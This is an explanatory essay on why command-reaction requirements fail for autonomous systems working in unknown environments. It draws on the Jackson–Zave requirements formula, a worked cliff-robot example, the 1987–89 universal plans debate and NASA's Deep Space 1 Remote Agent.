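# Why command-reaction requirements fail for autonomous systems in unknown environments

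## What a command-reaction requirement is and what it assumes

In engineering, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do or bring about. Engineers settle the requirements before they build the system, design it to meet them, and then test it against each one. Many requirements for software-controlled machines are command-reaction requirements, which name a command or event and the reaction the system must give to it, in the form "when X happens, the system shall do Y within Z seconds". Lift controllers, aircraft engines and traditional spacecraft have long lists of them.

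Autonomous systems fit this form badly. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper by an IEEE working group, describes an autonomous system as one that people tell what to achieve and that decides for itself how. Examples include planetary rovers, driverless taxis and undersea survey vehicles. The natural requirement for such a system is a mission-level requirement, which names a result, such as crossing a region safely, and leaves the actions to the system. Many of these systems also work in an unknown environment, meaning that engineers writing the requirements do not know every relevant feature of the surroundings, let alone every feature's value. Working without an operator does not by itself cause the difficulty. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day unattended, but the paper classes it as automated rather than autonomous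 because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict every decision it makes.

### Why engineers value the form

Glinz's university lecture notes, *Requirements Engineering I* (2019), give this example: when the reader senses a valid card, the system shall send the turnstile the command to unlock for one turn within 100 milliseconds. The sentence follows a template with slots for the condition, subject, action, object and any restriction. *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)*, a 2009 paper that introduced a widely taught set of such templates, explains that they are needed because ordinary prose is imprecise and a flaw in a top-level requirement spreads to lower levels, where it adds cost and delay.

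Designers can trace a requirement written to this template to the part that carries it out, in this example the routine that reads the card and drives the lock. Anyone who later changes that routine can look up which requirement to check again. Testers benefit even more, because the requirement includes a test oracle, the means every test needs of deciding whether the observed behaviour was correct. The tester presents a valid card, reads two time stamps from a log and compares the difference with 100 milliseconds. Two competent testers will reach the same verdict, and a project manager can count how many requirements have passed.

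This kind of work is called verification, which means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need where they use it. The turnstile could meet every written requirement and still fail validation if half the people in the queue had bicycles that didn't fit through it.

Spacecraft engineers extended the method from single commands to whole plans. Traditional flight software consists of low-level routines that operate the hardware and a sequence, which is a time-ordered list of commands that each call one routine. Engineers test every command by itself, then test each sequence as a whole before transmitting it, because commands that work alone can interfere with one another when they run in a particular order. A sequence has one path of execution, or at most a few, so testing it on the ground covers nearly everything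 the spacecraft is about to do. Under goal-based commanding, operators send the result they want and the spacecraft chooses the actions. Ground testing no longer provides the same coverage, because nobody can predict the exact order of commands without complete knowledge of the surroundings.

### Asking for a result instead

A toy example from the verification literature illustrates the contrast. A small, triangular, three-wheeled robot has to drive from one waypoint to another across a flat world that contains cliffs. A telescopic pole holds a downward-looking range sensor in front of it. The mission-level requirement is that the robot shall reach its destination in an environment that contains cliffs. Engineers can safely add that it shall not fall off a cliff and shall arrive within a certain time.

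Writing requirements one level lower causes problems. Suppose someone writes that when the robot detects a cliff, it shall stop, reverse one metre and turn left by 30 degrees. This requirement is easy to test, but it fixes part of the robot's decision-making before anyone knows where the cliffs are. On a narrow spur with a drop on the left, it may be the wrong move. If the engineers knew where every cliff was, they could plot a safe route in advance and would not need autonomy. Requirements for autonomous systems tend to become design decisions in this way, and engineers then have to predict the robot's circumstances, which autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary.

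Requirements stated as results also have a drawback, because they can be impractical to test directly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours when driven in daylight on major highways. This requirement is precise and concerns something people care about, but measuring it directly would mean running unverified vehicles on public roads for a very long time. Engineers of conventional systems therefore derive from it a reliability figure for each sensor, actuator and control unit, so that the parts together achieve the safety level. Whether the derivation is sound depends as much on roads, weather and other drivers as on the parts.

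### The formula of Jackson and Zave

In the 1990s the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how a requirement, a machine and its environment are related. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements in the environment, not in the machine. Zave, looking back on their joint work, goes further and says that for requirements the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The customer for a lift, for example, wants the car to come to the floor where someone pressed the button, and can say so without mentioning a computer. The computer can only switch a motor and read sensors, so it relies on given facts about the lift shaft to turn those actions into the movement the customer wants.

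Their framework has three parts. The requirement R is the condition that people want to be true in the world. The specification S is what the machine must do at its boundary, in terms of signals it can read and actions it controls. The environment assumptions, K, are statements about the surroundings that must be true for the specified reactions to achieve their purpose. (Jackson's 1997 paper uses the letter E for these.) The engineer's task is to show that

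S, K ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and K taken together, with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's lift example illustrates the dependence on K. A sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below floor level, and the car coasts up another 8 inches once the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. If wear in the winding gear lets the car coast for 12 inches, the controller still meets S because it cuts the motor at the right instant, but R fails because the car stops nearly four inches too high.

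Jackson also derives that a specification must finally break down into two kinds of statement if programmers are to implement it without knowing anything about the surroundings. The first is the command-reaction requirement, which has the form "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t". The second is a prohibition, a requirement that states what a system must never do, and it forbids e whenever c is true. In both, the machine controls e and can determine whether c is true from past events at its own boundary.

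This result shows that the command-reaction form is more than an old habit, because every program of this type, including the one inside an autonomous vehicle, ends up obeying rules of that form. It also explains why such requirements are so convenient to verify. They refer only to the machine's own signals, so a test bench is enough to check them. But a test bench cannot check K, and engineers get into trouble when they treat the list of reactions as the whole requirement and never write K down.

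In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde shows how a plausible assumption can lead software to meet its specification but fail its requirement. A car's electronic handbrake should release when the driver wants to pull away. Software cannot detect what the driver wants, so the designers reason that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, and that the controller may therefore release the brake when engine speed rises. But on a hot day the air conditioning switches on and also raises the engine speed, so the controller releases the brake as specified, even though the driver does not want to move. Van Lamsweerde recommends writing a satisfaction argument for each requirement, linking it to the specifications and assumptions that support it, so that engineers know what to revise when an assumption turns out to be false. A safety case, which is a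 structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, needs the same links.

The same weakness has contributed to deaths. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, overran the runway and went over an earth bank, as Ladkin recounts in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*. Two people died. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the crew had a warning of wind shear and came in fast, as their manual instructed. The aircraft touched down so lightly that the left landing gear did not compress far enough for the computer to register a landing, and the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, deployed about nine seconds late. Van Lamsweerde, more tentatively, points to another assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false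 when tyres slide on a film of water. The two accounts name different signals, but in both, the designers relied on a sensor reading to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, and on a wet and windy runway the reading did not show that it was.

### The robot at the edge

Invented figures for the cliff robot make a full calculation possible. Suppose the robot travels at 1 m/s and its sensor reaches 0.6 m ahead of the front wheel. The requirement R is that the robot shall not fall off a cliff. The specification S is a command-reaction requirement that the controller shall apply full brakes within 0.05 seconds of the sensor reporting no floor.

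The robot's stopping distance is the distance it travels while reacting plus the distance it travels while braking, vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration the ground allows. On a firm floor with a = 1 m/s², this is 0.05 m + 0.5 m = 0.55 m, so the robot stops with 5 cm to spare.

On loose ground the wheels slide, and a falls to 0.5 m/s². The robot still covers 0.05 m before it brakes, but it then needs 1 m to stop, so the total is 1.05 m and it goes over the edge. Its controller applied the brakes within 0.05 seconds, as S required, so a tester who replayed the log would mark that requirement as met. The false statement in K was that the ground everywhere allows a deceleration of at least 0.91 m/s², the minimum the formula gives for S to secure R.

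Once engineers know this, they can repair the argument in several ways. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) sorts such repairs by the part of the formula that changes. The engineers can change S, for instance by slowing the robot to just under 0.75 m/s, the speed at which it needs exactly 0.6 m on loose ground, or by moving the sensor further out on its pole. They can restate R if users do not mind a drop of a few centimetres. Or they can narrow K by declaring that the robot may work only on firm floors. Makers of automated vehicles do this when they define an operational design domain, the stated conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) for which they design the vehicle. Engineers can make these repairs only if someone has noticed that the ground matters.

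### Unknown values and unknown features

In the calculation above, the engineers included deceleration as a variable but didn't know its value. This is an ordinary kind of uncertainty. They could measure the deceleration on sand, gravel and wet tile, assume the worst figure and add a margin.

The angle of the cliff edge, by contrast, is an unknown feature to engineers who have not thought of it. The calculation implicitly assumed that the robot meets every edge head-on, and it had no variable for the angle. Suppose that the rear wheels sit 0.3 m behind the front wheel and 0.2 m to either side of the centre line, and that the robot approaches an edge running at 20 degrees to its path. When the sensor passes over the drop, the rear wheel on the nearer side has only about 0.35 m of ground left in front of it. The robot needs 0.55 m to stop, so it falls, even though the floor is firm, the sensor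 and brakes work, and the controller reacts on time. Measuring the deceleration more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

Tests help with a feature of the environment only after someone has listed it. If the robot can handle edges square to its path and at 45 degrees, engineers who understand its geometry can infer that it will handle the angles in between, but they can't infer anything about shallower ones. They also have to judge which features to leave out, which requires knowledge of the particular robot. This one measures range by sound, so the orientation of the stairs matters but their colour doesn't.

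An experiment on automated braking by Bennaceur and colleagues had the same limit. Their system combined a learned pedestrian detector with fixed braking logic, and they tested it in a driving simulator. A search program assembled scenarios from a grammar of actors, environments and behaviours, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. It found cases in which the car failed to brake properly for children, for people crossing from left to right and in poor weather. In the notation above, R held under the nominal assumptions K but failed under other, equally admissible assumptions, although the specification looked correct. The search is a good way to find bad combinations of known factors, but the reported experiments included no animals, so it could not have exposed a failure to brake for a dog, however long it ran. Bennaceur and colleagues do not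 claim that the search is complete, and their published software can already add pets, but the harder problem is a factor that nobody thinks to add.

Jackson gives a reason to always expect such factors. People build computers so that formal descriptions of them are reliable. For example, whether someone pressed a key has a definite answer. The physical world was not built this way, and a general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Leahy and colleagues conclude that, in verification, engineers cannot model aspects of the environment they do not know about, so they rely on expectations of what could happen.

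Engineers could at least write down the assumptions they do make, but a survey suggests that specialists often don't. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 321 formal guarantees and 423 supporting assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. The most common guarantee was safety. They classified more than half of the assumptions as being about the mathematical model of the system, and only 8.5% as being about sensing and perception, the part that failed at Warsaw. The survey covers research papers, not industrial projects, whose records may be better or worse.

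Some recent proposals try to make K easier to obtain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to draft requirements and environment assumptions from regulations, incident reports and other documents. It warns that a well-formed formula can still contain assumptions that the physical system does not support, so it keeps consistency checks, evidence and human review. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), which concerns agents built on language models, replaces a single proof of R at design time with a loop in which the agent acts, checks the outcome and adds what it has learned to K, until R follows at the end of the task. This is reasonable where a mistake does little harm and the agent can try again, but a robot that drives off a cliff before it learns that the ground is loose cannot try again.

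### Three ways of handling faults

Established methods for making software dependable have the same gap. *Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Helle, Schamai and Strobel, 2016), an analysis from Airbus's research group, divides these methods into fault avoidance, fault removal and fault tolerance. Drawing on earlier work by Mili and colleagues, it concludes that none of the three could yet cope with autonomous systems.

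Fault avoidance means keeping faults out of the system, for example by proving that the design and code conform to the requirements. But a learning system's behaviour also depends on knowledge it acquires later, which the proof cannot include. Fault removal means testing the system and correcting the faults found. It assumes that the system will behave in the field as it did in the test, which is false for a system that changes over time. Fault tolerance means adding routines that detect and recover from errors caused by the remaining faults. These routines compare actual behaviour with a formal description of correct behaviour, but at design time nobody has a description that covers all of an adaptive system's working conditions.

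Only the argument about fault tolerance explicitly assumes that the required behaviour is unknown. But fault avoidance and removal also depend on knowing that behaviour, since a proof needs a property to prove and a test needs an oracle. This matters because the Airbus objections to those two methods concern systems that learn, and the cliff robot does not learn. A proof of its braking software would remain valid for as long as the robot ran, and bench tests would correctly predict its reaction time in the field. The robot would still fall, because the people who wrote the proof and the tests had accepted "brake within 0.05 seconds" as the definition of correct behaviour.

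Runtime assurance uses a simple, well-checked monitor that takes over when a complex controller is about to cross a stated limit, so nobody has to predict everything the controller might do. Somebody must still state the limit and decide what should happen there. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. The vehicle might start braking earlier, stop, or keep driving only in less hazardous conditions, and the monitor alone cannot determine which response is right.

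## A reaction for every situation: the universal plans dispute of 1987 to 1989

The engineers in the examples so far wrote too few reactions, or the wrong ones. One possible remedy is to have a program write reactions until there is one for every situation the machine can distinguish. Artificial intelligence researchers argued over this idea between 1987 and 1989. They had robots in mind, and their usual test case was toy blocks.

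Planning programs of the time took a description of the starting state, the goal and the available actions, and searched for a sequence of actions that led from start to goal. As with a spacecraft's command sequence, any outside event could make the remaining steps useless. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed leaving out the starting state. His planner received only a goal and produced a universal plan, which gives an action for each situation the robot might face. The robot reads its sensors, looks up the action, carries it out and repeats. Schoppers wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), that such plans make "no assumptions whatever about the future".

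### Building the plan backwards

Schoppers's test problem has a robot arm, a table, three blocks and a mischievous baby. The robot must build a tower while the baby flattens towers, snatches blocks from the gripper and throws them. The robot may not touch the baby and cannot keep anything out of the baby's reach. Schoppers's patent *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* (1995) describes how a program can derive a plan for this world by working backwards from the goal.

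One smaller goal is to have block A on block B. The robot achieves this by lowering A onto B, which it can do only if it is holding A, nothing is on B and the arm is above B. Each of these conditions becomes a subgoal. To hold A, the robot must close the gripper around it, which requires an open gripper and nothing on top of A. To clear B, it must lift off whatever block is there, and that block must also have nothing on top of it. The planner follows each branch down until it reaches conditions that must already be true. It also orders subgoals that interfere with one another. For example, the robot has to clear B before it picks up A because the gripper holds only one block at a time.

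If picking up and putting down each count as one action, the plan reduces to six rules. The robot follows the first rule whose condition is true.

| Rule | Condition | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is on B | Stop |
| 2 | The robot is holding A, and B is clear | Put A on B |
| 3 | The robot is holding any block | Put it on the table |
| 4 | Some block is on B | Pick up the top block of that stack |
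| 5 | Some block is on A | Pick up the top block of that stack |
| 6 | None of the above | Pick up A |

Suppose the robot is holding A above a clear B when the baby snatches A and drops it on the table. Rule 6 applies, and the robot picks A up again. If the baby puts C on B instead, rule 3 makes the robot set A down and rule 4 makes it remove C. Nobody had to foresee either move, and the robot does no planning while it runs. The same rules work for three blocks or three hundred, because "the top block" means whichever block is on top.

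Each rule is a command-reaction requirement without the time limit. The planner derives all the rules from a mission-level requirement (A shall be on B) and a description of what each action does. Customers could therefore state the result they want, and testers would still get a list of reactions to check. The derivation is hard to get right even in this small world. According to Schoppers's patent, the method in his thesis was incomplete and partly incorrect because it could not work out the right order for three or more subgoals.

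### Ginsberg's count

Matthew Ginsberg, a researcher at Stanford, attacked the proposal in *Universal Planning*, published in the winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, and asked how large a circuit the robot would need to store one.

A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2^n situations if every combination of readings can occur. Even if the plan only decides whether to act or wait, each situation has two possible entries, so there are 2^(2^n) possible tables. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations and 2^1024 tables.

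The next step is to count circuits. Ginsberg built them from gates, components that take two yes-or-no inputs and give one output. A gate has four possible input combinations and therefore 16 possible types. Each of its two inputs can come from any of the n sensors or g gates, and so can the signal that drives the action. With g gates there are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

different circuits. A circuit stores only one table, so there must be at least as many circuits as tables if every table is to have one. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

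4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n) ≥ 2^n

The left side grows only slightly faster than g, while the right side doubles with every added sensor, so the number of gates has to grow almost as fast as 2^n. Solving for three values of n, and allowing one second to test each situation, gives these figures:

| Sensors (n) | Situations (2^n) | Gates needed, at least | Time to test every situation |
|---|---|---|---|
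| 10 | 1,024 | 63 | 17 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 36 million years |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10^90 | 3.5 × 10^87 | 6 × 10^82 years |

The gate figures apply to ordinary tables as well as the worst ones. With ten sensors, circuits of 50 gates, only 13 below the bound, can implement fewer than one table in 10^68. Rounding off the robot's movements would not help, because the calculation already assumes the crudest possible choice of action.

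Better hardware helps up to a point. Storing one bit for each of 2^50 situations takes about 140 terabytes, which was infeasible in 1989 but now fits on a handful of disks. But a robot with 300 yes-or-no sensors, which is not many for a robot, can distinguish 2^300 situations. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at about 10^80.

Ginsberg concluded that a robot in an uncertain world has "to look, to think, and only then to leap". He objected to the claim of having covered every situation, but not to preparing reactions for all the reasonably likely, or even vaguely likely, contingencies.

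### Useful tables are not random

David Chapman replied in the same issue with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He was a graduate student at MIT who, with Phil Agre, had built Pengi, a game-playing program that made no plans. He pointed out that Ginsberg's count concerns arbitrary functions and isn't specific to robots. The same reasoning would show that vision is impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. Vision is possible because real scenes have structure, and Chapman expected the relation between perception and action to have structure too.

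Much depends on Ginsberg's assumption that every combination of readings can occur, as the blocks show. Recording what each of three blocks rests on takes nine yes-or-no features (A on B, A on C, A on the table and so on), which have 512 combinations. Only 13 of these describe possible arrangements, because a block rests on one thing at a time and holds at most one other block, and blocks cannot rest on each other in a circle.

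Ginsberg had offered a harder example, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", with more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. In one day Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that handles 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. Its decision-making part has 152 gates. Blockhead works by moving a few markers around its view of the scene. One marker locates the bottom block of the stack to be copied, and another locates a spare block with the same letter. A third moves up to the top of whatever is covering the spare block, so that Blockhead can move the covering blocks to the table one at a time. Blockhead then puts the spare block in place and moves on to the next letter. Because it never records the rest of the scene, it treats arrangements that differ only in irrelevant blocks as the same. The markers also serve as memory, so identical sensor readings can lead to different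 actions, which Ginsberg's definition does not allow.

The figure of 152 gates makes the program look somewhat simpler than it is, because it leaves out the simulated visual system, which does much of the processing and reads the blocks' positions directly from the program's data. Ginsberg had already complained that Nils Nilsson, another researcher in the debate, could solve the fruitcake problem only by inventing sensors for it, including one that reported how much of the word was finished. This complaint applies less to Chapman's markers, since almost all the operations on them are general-purpose.

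*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended the memory use of universal plans by describing them as caches, which store earlier results to make responses faster. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) reported that his plans for a world of N blocks grew only as N³, while the number of states grows roughly as N^N. Going from 10 blocks to 20 therefore raises the number of states from about 10^10 to 10^26 but makes the plan only about eight times larger. He attributed the difference to variables, which let one rule refer to any block.

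Others proposed computing some reactions when the robot needs them. Nilsson suggested that one entry in the table could be "plan", which would run a planning program. Stan Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling allowed arbitrary computation between the sensors and the table. Ginsberg agreed that this avoided the problem, but thought it reduced the universal plan to a way of storing plans already made. In his rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action in every situation, from cached plans, which specify one only in some situations. Chapman disliked the hybrids because he thought planning took so much computation, and reactive systems were so short-sighted, that combining them would be useless.

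Ginsberg himself raised the most awkward objection to his argument: a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so the count seems to rule out planners along with tables. He answered with the intuition that people solve such problems by figuring out what to do, and that machines could imitate them. But if a planner of modest size always finds the right action, the table of right actions is one of the rare tables with a short description. The count shows that any workable controller must exploit regularities in its surroundings, though not necessarily while it runs.

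### What complexity theory added

In 1996 Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, replaced the argument about average tables with a theorem about planning problems. In their theorem, a plan is small if its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, fast if the time it takes to choose an action has the same limit, and complete if it reaches the goal from every state in which this is possible. They proved that for some families of problems no plan has all three properties, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of computational problems, collapses to one of its lower levels. Most theorists believe it does not.

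Their proof turns logic puzzles called 3SAT into planning problems. A puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions, each satisfied by any one of three switch settings. The robot can set each switch once and tick off the conditions that the setting satisfies. Its goal is to tick off the whole list. If the puzzle has a solution, a complete plan will reach the goal in at most 8n³ + 2n actions. A plan that was also small and fast would provide a quick way to solve every puzzle of that size, but nobody knows a quick general method for solving 3SAT.

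The problem is easy without the limit on size, because an enormous decision tree can store the right action for every state and find it after checking each feature once. It is also easy without the limit on time, because the "plan" can be a planning program that computes a shortest route to the goal, returns the first step and starts again after the robot has taken it. Run-time planning is therefore a small but slow universal plan, so Ginsberg's contrast between looking up an action and thinking about it is partly a matter of degree. The program has to find a shortest route, because if it accepts any valid one, it may switch a feature on, plan again, switch it off and repeat this forever.

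Jonsson and Backstrom also report a 1994 result by Bart Selman. On similar assumptions, for some goals in the blocks world, no small, fast universal plan always finds the fewest moves. Blockhead is consistent with this because it puts covering blocks on the table whether or not that is the shortest way.

More recent work has examined which other problems have compact plans. *What Planning Problems Can* reports that many standard domains have simple policies that work with any number of objects, but its analysis suggests that neural networks of fixed size probably cannot solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in general. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) proves that one type of compact policy cannot solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, because moving d disks takes at least 2^d − 1 moves and these policies produce only plans whose length is polynomial in the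 number of objects. In *FONDANT*, Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) present a planner that stores each action with a set of facts and considers it in every state where those facts are true. It solved at least as many test problems as its rivals in every domain, though the general problem still takes exponential time in the worst case.

### What the features leave out

These results describe how large or slow a plan must be once someone has chosen its features. Ginsberg did not address how to choose them, because he assumed that the sensors give enough information to determine the right action. If that assumption is false, even a small, complete table can fail.

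Suppose the baby has gotten syrup on the gripper, and block A sticks to it. The robot is holding A, and B is clear, so it follows rule 2 and lowers A onto B, opens the gripper and raises the arm. A comes up with the arm. The robot is still holding A, and B is still clear, so it repeats rule 2 until someone stops it. Rule 2 is the table's entry for this situation, and it is correct whenever the gripper is clean.

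Let f(w) be the feature values that the robot reads in a state of the world w, and let u be its plan, so that it performs the action u(f(w)). If two states w₁ and w₂ have the same feature values, then u(f(w₁)) = u(f(w₂)) for every possible u. When the two states need different actions, no plan that uses only these features can be right in both. This limit of vocabulary is separate from the limit of size, because extra memory, faster processors and better compression leave f unchanged. Someone has to add a feature for stickiness, which doubles the number of combinations and so makes the size problem worse.

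Schoppers's own descriptions contain this restriction. The 1987 abstract describes reactions for "anticipated situations", and the patent requires sensors that can detect all the relevant conditions, directly or indirectly. His plans don't assume that events will happen in a particular order, but they rely on a fixed list of features that events can change.

Ginsberg came close to the same point when he imagined doing the task himself while the baby interfered. After the baby had moved his first block twice, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and it would matter whose baby it was. He used the example to argue that the right action depends on many sensors. The example also shows that the right action can depend on things the robot cannot sense, since Schoppers's blocks world has no bathroom or parents.

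A robot with memory could count its attempts, detect that rule 2 had failed five times and call for assistance, even if it had no feature for the cause. Learning can also help. Chapman admitted that Pengi could not recognize certain kinds of novel situation, and hoped that learning skills through practice might fix this. A system that learns from camera images may pick up a distinction that nobody named, such as the shine of syrup, if its training included cases where the distinction mattered. The equation above still applies, but f now depends on the camera and the training as well as on the designers' list.

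### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that designers could not list every relevant condition in advance, however patient they were. He called this difficulty the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper he gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. People can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. The rule that a robot holds a block once it has closed its gripper around it has the same problem, because the block must not be greasy, too heavy or nailed to the table.

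McCarthy proposed circumscription, a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that the only obstacles are those its knowledge implies, and withdraws its conclusion if it learns of another. The program can then act without checking an endless list of possible obstacles, but it will be wrong whenever there is one it doesn't know about. Each condition missing from the program's knowledge is an unwritten assumption about the environment.

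The argument relies on examples rather than a proof. It does not apply to chess or a simulated blocks world, where the rules define everything that can happen, and it is weaker in an assembly plant, where people control the surroundings. It also does not show how often a missing condition will matter in practice.

Planning at run time does not solve the problem. *Planning Agents* notes that planning theorists have traditionally assumed that the planner has all the relevant knowledge when it begins. The strongest type of plan in Aminof and colleagues' work is guaranteed to reach the goal whichever effects the environment produces, provided they are on the finite list that the modeller supplies for each action. If the list for "open the gripper" does not include the block staying attached, the plan is not guaranteed to work when syrup makes the block stick.

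### What a controller needs

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had already given a general condition for successful control in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. His law of requisite variety relates the number of different disturbances, D, to the number of different responses available to the controller, R, and the number of different outcomes that remain, O. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the controller gives the same response, then

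O ≥ D / R

With 12 disturbances and four responses, some response must serve at least three disturbances, so there will be at least three outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, the controller needs 12 responses and must be able to tell the disturbances apart. Even with 12 responses, if its sensors sort the disturbances into only four groups, at least three disturbances will share a group and receive the same response, which leads to at least three outcomes. A robot that could wipe its gripper would still have no signal to trigger the wiping if its sensors could not detect syrup.

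A controller needs enough variety for the situations that require different treatment, and these may be far fewer than the situations it can distinguish. Ashby's law does not imply that 2^n situations require 2^n responses, because its condition about outcomes fails when one response deals equally well with many disturbances. For example, putting the top block on the table works whichever block it is, and Blockhead handles its 10^56 arrangements with one physical action, applied to the blocks that the markers pick out.

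Run-time planning can supply some of this variety. A planner with ten actions can assemble 100,000 sequences of five, more than anyone would want to enter in a table by hand. But designers cannot use the law to find disturbances they have overlooked, because they need a list of disturbances before they can count D. They can sometimes reduce D by levelling the floor, fencing off the work area or keeping babies out of the room. Designers of spacecraft and planetary rovers can do much less of this.

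## Deep Space 1: the first spacecraft commanded by goals

In May 1999 NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of part of Deep Space 1, a probe on its way to an asteroid. Operators sent goals to Remote Agent, which worked out the commands on board. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022), a survey from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), calls this the first spaceflight of significant artificial intelligence software.

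### Timed sequences and fault rules

Operators normally steer a probe with timed commands. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues) gives the example of a sequence that turns a thruster on at a stated instant and off 2.3 seconds later. The timing is right only if the probe is pointing where its operators predicted. If it isn't, the probe usually abandons the sequence, shuts down almost everything and waits for new instructions from Earth. The equivalent goal is to keep the probe pointed at the target while the camera photographs it. A program pursuing this goal can correct for drift, or fire no thruster if the probe is already pointing the right way.

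Sequences work well between planets, where celestial mechanics accounts for most of what changes. They can't deal with equipment failures, which happen at unpredictable times, so engineers add onboard rules of the form "if this fault occurs, run that response". *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010) describes how the number of such rules grew at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). APL's Advanced Composition Explorer (ACE), launched in 1997, had 64. Each rule compared one sensor value with a limit or range and issued a command once the comparison had been true for a set number of checks. These rules were command-reaction requirements, stored almost word for word in the spacecraft's memory.

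| Spacecraft | Rules | What a rule's condition could contain |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 64 | One comparison |
| NEAR | 165 | Two comparisons joined by "and" or "or" |
| TIMED | 256 | Four comparisons |
| CONTOUR | 259 | Four comparisons |
| MESSENGER | 208 | Any formula, with any number of sensor values |
| New Horizons | 126 | As above |
| STEREO | 156 | As above |

All of ACE's responses had the same priority, so only one rule could control the spacecraft at a time. From NEAR's generation onwards, engineers added priority levels, so that the response to a serious fault could interrupt a lesser one, and let rules switch other rules on and off. Cancro now regards these additions as "the beginning of the end of the rule-based system". Each rule was still easy to read, but its effect depended on which others were active. CONTOUR's 259 rules form 33,411 pairs, and someone has to work out which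 of them interact, although most never do.

The number of rules later fell, but the rules became more complex. CONTOUR's rules averaged 2.4 values each and MESSENGER's averaged 10.2, so MESSENGER had more than three times as many values in total. Testing also slowed. On STEREO, acceptance tests of 66 autonomy requirements took 12 months and about 14 staff hours per requirement. APL also wrote new rules for every mission, even for duties that had not changed since ACE. The rules were still useful enough to fly on seven missions, but they were becoming harder to check as a system.

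### From a goal to commands

Remote Agent's designers wrote down how the spacecraft works and left the program to derive the responses. The project's validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), describes the program's three main parts: a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program called Livingstone.

For the flight, the planner had standing goals to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. In its model of the spacecraft, determining the orbit required pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable ones. The camera had to point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner added a turn wherever the probe would be facing another way. Thrusting was modeled as using 2,416 watts, and it required the engine to be in standby immediately before and after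 and the probe to hold a constant direction throughout. The planner searched for a timetable that satisfied all these constraints. A finished plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

The executive broke each activity into commands and checked their results. It treated a goal as a condition to maintain, so if a device was supposed to stay on for an hour but shut off after ten minutes, the executive turned it back on.

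Livingstone diagnosed the fault when a command did not have the expected result. Its model listed the possible modes of each component. A switch, for example, could be on, off, tripped, stuck or in an unknown mode. After every command, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of modes that matched the sensor readings. If a switch sensor reported that the camera was off while the camera was drawing its normal current, a broken sensor was more likely than a broken switch. Livingstone then used the same model to find the simplest repair, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. If every repair failed, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan that did not use the broken part.

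On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that swivels the engine shares an electronics board with the one that swivels the solar panels. Switching the board off and on is a reasonable fix for a fault in the engine's mechanism, but it also interrupts control of the panels. Whether that matters depends on what else the spacecraft is doing. A fixed response can therefore be wrong, and anyone writing an if-then rule would have to anticipate when.

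The unknown mode also improved on a list of faults, because it let Livingstone diagnose a component as failed even if its behaviour matched no failure the engineers had described. But the mode covered only components in the model, so it gave the program no way to detect an unfamiliar feature of the surroundings.

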